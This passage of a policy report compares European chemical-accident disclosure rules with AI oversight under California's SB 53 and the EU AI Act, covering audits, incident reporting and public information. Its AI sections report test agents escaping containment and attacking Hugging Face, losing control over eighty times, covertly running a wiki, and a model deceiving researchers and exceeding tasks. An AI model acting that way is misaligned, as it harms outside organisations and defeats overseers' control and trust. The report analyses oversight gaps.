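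| Are there routine inspections? | Yes | No | No |
| Is a false statement an offence? | National law decides | Yes, in answer to a Commission request | Yes, including in public |
| Can an authority stop the activity? | It must, if precautions are seriously deficient | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Not under SB 53 |

The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company for giving misleading answers to its requests for information, but has no similar rule about what the company tells the public. California's ban on false statements covers public ones, but no state official routinely sees the document that would show that a statement is false.

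Outside evaluators do some of this checking. The EU code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is as safe as an accepted reference model or the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how much outside evaluators were involved. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually give evaluators access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when evaluators work, what they examine and what they publish.

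An inquiry in the summer of 2026 had an even closer link to the company. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research group METR investigated. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages between them. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. That reliance means readers can't treat the findings as an independent check.

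Employees can sometimes see what evaluators can't. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report serious dangers, and requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, writes that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed an invented test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

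### Complaints and enforcement up to December 2026

Before any law applied, some developers published late or not at all. In 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a model card, a short report on the model's tests and limits. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model. At most, these companies broke voluntary promises. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and the Midas Project, a small non-profit, has twice accused OpenAI of violating this requirement.

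The first complaint, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had judged this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence, only substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

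OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but the company published the clarification with the model instead of changing the framework first. A promise doesn't bind a company much if the company can decide what the promise means when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Chemical operators have less room to do this because the authority interprets the directive.

The second complaint, made in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a framework for regulators, committing to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories of danger, including loss of control. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the three models' system cards, and no sections matching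 the four categories.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It explained that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its risk management and that the May framework shows how its practices fit particular regulations. This explains why the cards follow the older document but not why they omit the tiers. According to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control at all. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which weakens any argument OpenAI could make that it had promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them. The omission is well documented, and the argument that it broke the law is strong, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

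Both complaints came from outsiders comparing one public document with another. This method can find a missing tier, but it can't show whether a published tier is correct.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further over the Hugging Face attack. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)) and sued the company in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, and has since admitted to losing control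 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These are allegations, and the complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If that is true, California's attorney general had less information in November 2026 than a Seveso inspector would have had before the accident.

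The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office acted because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these cases. One reason may be that the Act excludes models used in research before they go on the market.

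As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office's powers are only four months old, so the absence of fines is weak evidence of reluctance to enforce.

### Proposals for independent checks

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by experts for the state in 2025, called "trust but verify". In their November 2026 guide to the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The guide recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also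 says that California must decide early how detailed frameworks should be. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports this, since a vague clause gave both sides an argument.

Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. The record so far is consistent with that. The missing risk tiers have led to no known penalty, while the lawsuit followed a two-and-a-half-day attack on another company.

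Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits by independent experts with secure access to confidential information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would test its claims against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for frontier AI. Level 2, for the most advanced companies, would give auditors more access and make them less dependent on the company's word. A level 2 report would not prove that a company had been honest, because auditors could rule out serious deception only at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

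The paper also recommends accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. The Commission does something similar for Seveso when it collects national inspection figures and criticises governments. The paper's other recommendations are legal protection for good-faith auditors, audit requirements in government contracts, and pilots of the two higher levels.

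Cost is a common objection, and METR's inquiry gives a rough idea of it. For the invented developer, 400,000 dollars is 0.02 per cent of its annual revenue of 2 billion dollars, so it could pay for ten such inquiries without much difficulty. A non-profit could not, and investigators' time is also limited. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who chairs the AI Act's scientific panel, told reporters that investigators were using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time". Mandatory audits would increase demand for the few people who can do them. If the law took effect before there were enough auditors, companies might get quick, superficial audits.

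Independence is harder to secure, because an auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from the proposal. The Carnegie guide lists one author who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who has joined OpenAI, and another author now at the state office that receives SB 53 filings. These disclosed moves don't discredit the work, but they show how small the pool of experts is. If a public body chose the auditors and paid them from a levy on all large developers, that would weaken the link between company and auditor more than waiting periods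 would.

California's SB 813, which the legislature passed in August 2026, would have the state certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. Certification would help readers recognise a competent evaluator, but it wouldn't by itself determine who pays the evaluator.

Companies also object that auditors could leak their secrets. Accountants and security testers already handle sensitive material under strict contracts, and the proposal would let a few auditors read the most dangerous parts on company premises. This protects secrets reasonably well, but the public has to trust the auditor's judgement. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted report that covers the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and giving the full text to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. For a level 2 audit, regulators should always get the full text,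 because otherwise only the auditor and the company could compare it with the summary.

### The date, scope and author of the last check

A developer could easily publish the date, scope and author of its last external check. The entry would need more detail than Annex V requires for a Seveso site visit, because the chlorine site's neighbour already knows that an official made the visit and that the law specified what to examine. "Outside testers examined this model in October 2026" could mean two weeks of testing with every safeguard removed or an afternoon with the public chatbot.

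For the invented developer, a useful entry might read: "From 5 to 16 October 2026, an outside laboratory that we chose and paid tested whether the version on general sale could help with cyber attacks and biological weapons. It did not test for loss of control. We could correct factual errors in its report but not change its conclusions. Two recommendations remain open."

The line about open recommendations improves on Annex V, because readers may otherwise take a recent date as approval. The entry should also state what would make the check out of date, such as new tools or looser safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

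Readers can tell that a check is overdue only if the law sets an interval. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but the EU and California have no fixed schedule for external checks. Checks also have to cover unreleased models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, which a check made only at release could have missed. The entry should therefore give the date when an outsider last examined the models that the company uses only internally, or state that no outsider has.

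## Informing the public during and after an accident

European law adds duties that start when an accident happens, because a safety leaflet helps only if people know when to follow it. If a hose burst at the hypothetical chlorine site at three in the morning and gas drifted towards the houses, a family with the leaflet in a kitchen drawer would still need someone to tell them to act on it.

### Duties in the first hours

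Article 5 of the Aarhus Convention requires public authorities to act when there is an imminent threat to human health or the environment, whether natural or caused by people. They must immediately give the people who may be affected any information the authorities hold that could help prevent or limit the harm, even if nobody has asked for it. Directive 2003/4/EC repeats the duty for EU countries. Neither text sets a limit in hours.

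Under Seveso III, the operator must put its emergency plan into effect as soon as a major accident happens or an uncontrolled event could reasonably lead to one. It must also tell the authority what happened, which substances are involved, what it has done, and what data exist for judging the effects. The operator must correct any of this information that it later learns was wrong. The authority must inform the people likely to be affected and investigate the causes.

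Residents hear from officials, who depend on the operator for most of the facts. Governments must test the emergency plans for the areas around upper-tier sites at least every three years, but in 2022 they had not done so for 21 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's 2025 report on the directive. Most governments blamed the pandemic, and some cited shortages of staff or money.

### The Lubrizol fire in Rouen

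At 2:39 a.m. on 26 September 2019, a night-shift worker saw flames ten metres high at a neighbouring site in Rouen, France, and called the fire brigade. The fire burned through the storage areas of Lubrizol, which makes additives for lubricants, and through an adjoining warehouse. The table follows the chronology in *Fire on two industrial sites with adjoining storage areas* (2021) by BARPI, the French environment ministry's accident-analysis office.

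| Time | Step taken to inform people | Time since the worker saw the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 4:50 | The prefecture, the state's local office, posts a message on social media | 2 h 11 min |
| 6:00 | It advises people in 13 municipalities to stay indoors | 3 h 21 min |
| 6:24 | The prefect speaks on the radio | 3 h 45 min |
| 6:45 | Officials send out an alert to close 225 schools | 4 h 6 min |
| 7:50 | Sirens sound at the Lubrizol plant | 5 h 11 min |
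| 14:30 | The prefect sends mayors a message through an automated alert system | 11 h 51 min |

The delay in sounding the sirens can be partly defended, because people asleep indoors were already taking most of the precautions the sirens would have signalled, and early tests found no acutely toxic gas. But people sleeping beside an open window or leaving for an early shift did not have the same protection. The smoke plume was 22 kilometres long and passed over 215 municipalities. Nobody died, but 254 people sought urgent medical treatment over the next three weeks, and nine of them had short stays in hospital.

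Residents then wanted to know what they had breathed. The prefecture published a list of the burnt products on 1 October, after days of protests, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The list covered more than 5,250 tonnes, including 3,300 tonnes of "multi-purpose additives". BARPI later put the total at about 9,500 tonnes, including another 4,250 tonnes from the warehouse, some of it Lubrizol's. The first list seems to have covered little more than half of what burned. The warehouse had no safety report, although it stood less than ten metres from Lubrizol's outdoor drums.

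Government experts, like residents, needed the list. They first used the safety data sheets of Lubrizol's products to estimate what was in the smoke, but they couldn't refine their models of the fallout or decide where to take samples until they knew the exact quantities.

BARPI's English text calls Lubrizol a lower-tier site, but *The industrial fire in Rouen*, from the national public health agency Santé publique France, describes it as upper-tier. The agency is probably right, since the plant had a safety report and officials activated an emergency plan for the surrounding area, both of which are features of upper-tier sites. The delays therefore happened at a site where the strictest Seveso duties applied.

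According to BFMTV's *Incendie de l'usine Lubrizol* (2020), a Senate inquiry that reported in June 2020 mostly approved of the authorities' technical handling of the crisis but found that they had been unable to inform the public clearly. Modern Ghana, a news site, reports that the senators also criticised late and incomplete health monitoring, and communication that aimed more to reassure people than to inform them. A later health study found no long-term risk, but the prefect had made the two operators carry it out. People who had needed to protest to get a list of chemicals were unlikely to trust the operators' findings. The government planned to have its own institute review the study.

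In September 2020 the French government presented new rules on storage, warehouses and stock records. Operators of many hazardous sites must now keep an up-to-date list of what each storage area holds, with a plain-language version that the prefect can give to the public. France also set up an office to investigate industrial accidents. In June 2022 it launched FR-Alert, which sends warnings to mobile phones in a chosen area. EU telecoms law required such a system by that month, so the fire was not the only reason for the launch.

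### Reportable accidents and the eMARS database

Governments must report major accidents to the European Commission if they meet the criteria in Annex VI of Seveso III, most of which are numerical thresholds. The table lists the main criteria and applies them to the chlorine site.

| Criterion | Threshold | At the chlorine site |
|---|---|---|
| Substance involved | 5 per cent of the upper-tier quantity | 1.25 tonnes of chlorine |
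| Death or injury | One death, or a stay of at least 24 hours in hospital for six people on the site or one person outside it | One neighbour in hospital overnight and through the next day |
| People evacuated or kept indoors for more than two hours | 500 person-hours | 200 people for three hours |
| Loss of water, power, gas or telephone for more than two hours | 1,000 person-hours | 400 people for three hours |
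| Damage to property | 2 million euros on the site or 500,000 euros outside it | A burnt-out storage building |
| Effects in another country | Any direct effect | None, as the site is far from any border |

Other criteria cover environmental damage, such as long-term harm to ten kilometres of river. An accident needs to meet only one criterion. If a one-tonne drum of chlorine leaked, the release would be 4 per cent of the upper-tier quantity, too little to count by weight. But if police kept 200 people indoors for three hours, the total would be 600 person-hours and the government would have to report the accident. None of the criteria depends on who or what caused the accident. This matters because two years after the Rouen fire, investigators still hadn't established where it began.

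Governments can also report smaller accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but didn't) if the reports would help others prevent accidents. The reports go into eMARS, a public database that the Commission's Major Accident Hazards Bureau runs. The public entries don't identify the site or the operator, so residents can't use eMARS to look up a nearby plant. But this anonymity probably makes national authorities more willing to describe mistakes frankly, and engineers at other plants can still learn from the entries.

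The Commission reports that an incident takes between six months and two years, on average, to reach the database, because governments often wait for investigations and court cases to finish. It counts 87 published entries for 2019 to 2022: 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one "other" event. Recorded major accidents fell from 24 in 2021 to 6 in 2022, probably at least partly because of late reporting.

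Some of the Commission's figures are also inconsistent. Its text gives 40 deaths and 155 injuries for the four years, but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24 and 96. It reports an average of 22 major accidents a year, which matches the average for all 87 entries, including near misses. The 62 major accidents alone average fewer than 16 a year. Because the database is public, outsiders can notice such mistakes and check the entries.

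### Reporting deadlines for AI incidents

The AI laws require developers to report certain incidents to an authority, not to the public.

| Rules | Deadline for the developer's first report | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No set publication |
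| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An annual summary from 2027, anonymised and combined |
| New York (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Whatever the new state office decides to require |

Residents of Rouen had the list of burnt products five days after the fire, while California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state. The comparison is a little unfair, because an authority can need time to understand a report about a model, and California has a 24-hour rule for emergencies. But SB 53 does not require an official who receives such an urgent warning to pass it on to the people in danger.

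In Europe the Aarhus duty might fill that gap. Its wording covers any imminent threat to human health, whether or not the threat comes from pollution. If a developer told a government that someone was about to attack hospitals with its model, officials would arguably have to warn the hospitals and their patients at once. The officials could reply that Article 5 is about environmental information, as its title indicates, and no court seems to have settled the point.

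The definitions may matter more than the deadlines. California's law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. It also covers theft of a model or loss of control over one, but only if somebody is hurt. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

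When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same attack was reportable under the EU law but that future ones may not be. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, and in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

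### How the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The details came from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had set (summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

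The public learned of the decision from a newspaper and the company's confirmation rather than from a legally required document. SB 53 did not require a transparency report because OpenAI never released the model, and any summary of its internal risks would have gone to California's emergency office in confidence. The deception might have counted as a critical safety incident, but outsiders can't tell because that depends on the kind of test and how much the risk rose.

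An entry in a database of near misses would inform the public about OpenAI's shelved model and let other developers learn from what went wrong, without alarming anyone. There is a reasonable argument that OpenAI owed the public nothing, because its tests caught the problem and nobody was harmed. A chemical company that abandons a new process after a bad laboratory trial doesn't have to tell its neighbours either. But a shelved model, unlike an abandoned process, can stay on the company's computers, and an unreleased model was chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

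### An open database for AI incidents

The last column of the table below gives suggested fixed criteria that would have put four events of 2026 into such a database. No current law contains these criteria.

| Event | How the public learned of it | Criterion that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it | A model enters someone else's computer system without permission |
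| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during testing | Anthropic announced it, days after OpenAI's disclosure | The same |
| OpenAI's agents take over a disused German wiki | Outside researchers found it | Agents operate outside their permitted environment for more than 24 hours |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A newspaper reported it and OpenAI confirmed it | A developer cancels or delays a release after a failed safety test (near miss) |

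The companies themselves disclosed the first two events, and Fortune reported Anthropic's announcement on 31 July. The wiki case is less encouraging. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents used the site for two months in the spring, wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, but Reuters found that its leaders had known for weeks. The European Commission later said it had received an incident report but did not say when. Nobody has shown that the agents did measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any of the EU code's deadlines applied.

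A criterion based on what the agents did, without requiring proof of harm, would have removed that doubt and limited the company's choice of what to reveal. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. This voluntary scheme is the closest thing in AI to an open near-miss log, and other developers can learn from it, but OpenAI decides what to report. California claims that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control in testing, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026).

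OpenAI disputes the state's account. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), a spokesperson said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. Both accounts could be accurate, since the company could have been open about its largest incident and silent about dozens of smaller ones. Fixed criteria for reporting incidents would let an investigator compare the number of qualifying events in the company's files with the number it reported.

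Public databases of AI incidents exist, but none can force companies to contribute. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news stories and separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause it. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is a hazard entry. The monitor helps readers find what journalists have covered, but it can't include a near miss that a company keeps quiet.

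An AI incident database should publish entries faster than eMARS does, because developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An entry that appeared two years after an incident would describe a model that few people still used. The regulator could publish a short preliminary entry within weeks and correct it later, much as Seveso III requires operators to correct what they tell the authority.

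Anonymity does little when a handful of companies train the most capable models, because readers could often guess the name. The regulator should name the developer when an incident affects outsiders. It could leave the name out of near-miss entries at first, so that companies have less reason to hide near misses. California's annual summary will be anonymous and will also combine incidents, so readers may not be able to follow how any single one happened. The database should therefore give each incident its own entry.

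### Harm without a clear start, place or cause

The Rouen fire had a known time, 2:39, and a known address, whereas a cyber attack can begin months before anyone notices. A deadline that runs from the developer's discovery of an incident may never start if the developer doesn't look, and researchers outside the company found the wiki. Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, the emergency office "shall" review developers' incident reports but only "may" review reports from members of the public. Requiring the office to review public reports too would be an easy improvement.

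An AI incident may also happen in several countries at once. If agents running on rented computers in one country attack companies in five others, each government will see only part of the event. EU countries partly solve this problem for industrial accidents by using the same form in eMARS, and under Annex VI, direct effects across a border are enough on their own to require a report. But a frontier developer's incident could affect countries with no reporting rules.

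The hardest problem is establishing whether an AI model was involved. The Annex VI criteria don't depend on fault, but they do depend on someone being able to tell that a dangerous substance was involved, which is easy when a drum is burning. Suppose a criminal uses the invented developer's model to plan a cyberattack on a hospital, a second company's model to write the code, and their own experience to choose the target. The hospital would know only that its computers had stopped working. The developers would have records of what the criminal typed but might never connect them to the attack. Similarly, investigators might never find out whether a model wrote a false story that spread before an election.

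The EU code's safety chapter covers part of this problem. According to its tenth recital, the information that could explain an incident is often scattered, and companies may lose or overwrite it before they know anything has happened. Developers should therefore document it in advance, the same lesson France drew about stock lists at chemical sites. For the hospital attack, the regulator could open an entry marked "model involvement suspected" and ask every large developer to search its records for the hospital's name and the attack code. That would work only while the companies kept the records, so the law would have to set a minimum retention period. A long one would mean storing millions of innocent people's conversations.

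## Finding out whether disclosure works

According to the European Commission's 2025 report, European governments said the public hazard statement was permanently available for 96 per cent of all hazardous sites. They also reported actively providing safety advice around 96 per cent of upper-tier sites in 2022, up from 91 per cent in the previous period. But Seveso III doesn't require governments to check whether people have read and understood the information, and nearly all the countries at the workshop that Struckl and Wood describe said they didn't.

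### What the official figures count

The figures have improved over a decade. Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017) found that the public had been actively given information about 81 per cent of upper-tier sites in 2012–2014, and attributed the shortfall partly to sites that had only just entered the upper tier.

It is less clear what counts as active. The Commission reports that 22 countries kept safety advice available on the internet, the most common method, while only five used leaflets. Residents have to find a web page themselves, so the 96 per cent may include advice that nobody sent out. The Commission doesn't break the figure down by method.

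The European Commission has considered better measures before. While the first Seveso directive was in force, it obtained a study that tested how well public communications worked and proposed a standard method for checking them in the field, according to CORDIS's *Public information on major industrial accident hazards*. In 2017 it planned new indicators of how well Seveso III performs (European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2017)665*). In 2027 governments will use a new reporting format that focuses on numerical and standardised data. A comprehension score would suit that format, but someone would have to measure comprehension first.

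Casualty figures can't show whether disclosure works, because accidents rarely hurt people outside the site. Governments reported no deaths among neighbours from 2005 to 2014 and one from 2019 to 2022. A country could send out useless leaflets for twenty years and no one could tell from the death toll.

### From a leaflet to a safer site

According to *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of American disclosure laws, disclosure changes nothing unless people notice the information, understand it and act on it, and the organisation that disclosed it then responds to what they do. The table applies this cycle to the invented site with 15 tonnes of chlorine.

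| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | A neighbour reads the leaflet or finds the website | The neighbour recognises the leaflet |
| Understood | The neighbour knows what the siren means | The neighbour explains it correctly without prompting |
| Acted on | The neighbour goes indoors during an alarm, or objects to a plan to store more chlorine | Behaviour in a drill, or comments sent to the authority |
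| Answered by the discloser | The company stores less chlorine or improves its safeguards | A change that the company can date and explain |

If half the neighbours notice the leaflet, half of those understand it and half of those act on it, only one neighbour in eight acts. For emergency advice, that action is enough, since a family that shuts its windows is safer whatever the company does. When the aim is to make the company change, the neighbours' actions must also lead it to do so. The official availability figures cover only whether people could get the information, which comes before any of these steps.

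### What neighbours remember

In a three-year project funded by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, researchers questioned residents around seven hazardous sites, using focus groups and an exercise in sorting statements (Walker, Simmons and colleagues, 1998, *Public Perception of Risks Associated with Major Accident Hazards*). At four of the sites, the British rules that implemented the first Seveso directive required companies to inform residents. According to Gordon Walker's slides summarising the results, *Risk Perception, Major Accident Hazards and Pipelines*, residents had "far from perfect recall" of the emergency advice, and it didn't help that some companies mixed the advice with public relations.

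Residents had also found practical flaws in the advice. They asked how they would hear a siren with the windows shut and the stereo on, and what to do if they were on a bus. Some couldn't see how turning off a gas heater would protect them from poisonous gas. People who sold their houses didn't pass the leaflet on. During real accidents, some residents had ignored the instructions and watched. Testing whether residents remembered the advice would not have revealed these problems, because they could remember it and still have good reason to doubt it.

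*Major Accident Prevention Risk Communication Effectiveness* (Řeháček, Dlabka and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 1,067 adults living in the emergency zones of upper-tier sites in nine of the Czech Republic's 14 regions. Regional authorities had to give everyone in these zones a leaflet. When interviewers showed people the leaflet for their own zone in autumn 2013, 16 per cent said they had seen it before. Fewer than a third of those, about 50 people, knew where they had put it.

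Two-thirds of respondents thought they knew what to do in an accident, but only 14 per cent of the sample gave the right response to every hazard at their local site. Many of the wrong answers were general reactions such as running away. A quarter correctly identified the type of accident that threatened them. More than a quarter expected to recognise an accident by its effects, such as an explosion or difficulty breathing, although the leaflets explained that sirens would announce it.

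These results may somewhat understate how well people know what to do, because the researchers marked answers against official advice and accept that running away could sometimes be the better choice. They may also overstate it, because only about one in four or five of the people approached took part, and people who care about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Neither problem is likely to explain why so few people recognised the leaflet.

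Leaflets were still respondents' second most popular choice of source, after the internet. Respondents trusted the fire service and police most and the companies least. They also trusted their town hall more than the regional authority, which sent the leaflets. The same text might therefore do better with the fire service's name on it, and this would be cheap to test.

Fenet and Daudé (2020), in *La population, grande oubliée des politiques de prévention et de gestion territoriales*, tested whether people in Rouen knew how to respond to the national warning siren. In April and May 2018, sixteen months before the Lubrizol fire, an interviewer stopped 712 people in public places and played them the siren on a tablet without explaining it. A third said they would carry on with what they were doing. Only 18 per cent said they would look for shelter, and 10 per cent said they would flee, which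 the official advice discourages.

Most people thought they knew the sound, but the most common explanation was that it was the routine test on the first Wednesday of the month. Thirty per cent recognised it as the national warning. After the interviewer explained that the siren meant an industrial accident, 43 per cent could name at least two of the official instructions. People need to know both the signal and the instructions to act in time, but fewer than 20 per cent did.

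The Rouen survey is weak evidence that leaflets help. The prefecture had distributed a leaflet in the area in 2016, and 56 per cent of residents knew the instructions, compared with 35 per cent of commuters, whom such campaigns usually miss. But residents also live near the factories and have more chances to hear about them from neighbours, so the leaflet may account for little of the difference. A survey before the 2016 campaign would have helped to separate these causes.

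### When people know and still don't act

People who know about a risk don't always act on it. Tarragona, in Spain, has about thirty chemical and petrochemical companies close to the city. *Factores que inhiben la movilización social* (Espluga Trenc, Farré Coma et al., 2014) used a 2006 telephone survey of 400 people and eight focus groups to study why residents so rarely protested. It ruled out ignorance of the risks as the reason. People saw benefits in the industry, trusted those who managed it, or depended on it too much to object. Of those surveyed, 16 per cent had worked in the local petrochemical industry, and 74 per cent had someone close to them who worked or had worked in it.

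An authority that counted complaints would therefore have learned little about how well Tarragona's residents understood the danger. People may stay silent because they are satisfied, feel powerless or never saw the information.

People's ability to follow advice can also depend on others. Rouen's official advice to people outdoors was to shelter in the nearest building, but when Fenet and Daudé asked 33 managers and security staff of shops, banks and other public premises whether they would let people in during an alarm, 20 said no. Among drivers, 37 per cent thought they would be safe in their cars, although the advice was to leave them. Better leaflets for pedestrians wouldn't get them into those buildings, so an evaluation has to include the people whose cooperation the advice assumes.

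Drills come closer to measuring behaviour. In April 2024 the Catalan authorities sounded 52 chemical-alarm sirens around Tarragona and along the Ebro, and sent a warning to mobile phones in an area with 189,000 inhabitants. Ebre Digital's *Totes les sirenes de risc químic de Tarragona i l'Ebre s'activen* (2024) reports that 84 per cent of people surveyed afterwards had received the phone message, and that about 12,000 pupils practised sheltering. The survey figure shows only that the message arrived, while the school exercise tested whether people could act on a warning, at least for children who had teachers to guide them. Barcelona City Council also follows its siren tests with a brief survey.

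Few people seem to use their right to request documents either. Swords (2015), in *Seveso III*, cites a British regulator's statement that it had redacted two safety reports in eight years, and infers that the public had requested two. Britain had kept these reports off its public registers since 2001 for security reasons, so people may not have known they could ask. Counting requests doesn't show whether people were uninterested or unaware of their right, so a survey is needed too.

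### Toxic-release reporting in the United States

The fullest evidence that disclosure can change companies comes from a different kind of duty. In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, the US Congress required manufacturers to report every year how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they released. The EPA published the first figures, known as the Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies with higher reported emissions in the US Toxics Release Inventory, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. Nationally, reported releases of the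 chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 45 per cent between 1988 and 1999.

This looks like the whole chain at work, but there are several reasons to doubt that disclosure caused all of the fall:

- **The figures are the companies' own estimates.** Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared them with the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always match the measurements. For lead and nitric acid, even the pattern of digits in the reports looked wrong.
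- **Small users don't have to report.** A factory that drops just below the reporting threshold seems to have stopped polluting. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could explain as much as 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.
- **Other pressures grew at the same time.** Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA was asking companies to make voluntary cuts.
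- **Nobody had measured the starting point.** The law that required disclosure also created the data, so there is no comparable record of emissions before companies knew that the public would see them.

The comparison between companies is stronger evidence than the national total, because a general change in the law should have affected all the companies in an industry. One weakness is that the companies investors punished may have been the ones with the most waste that was cheap to cut.

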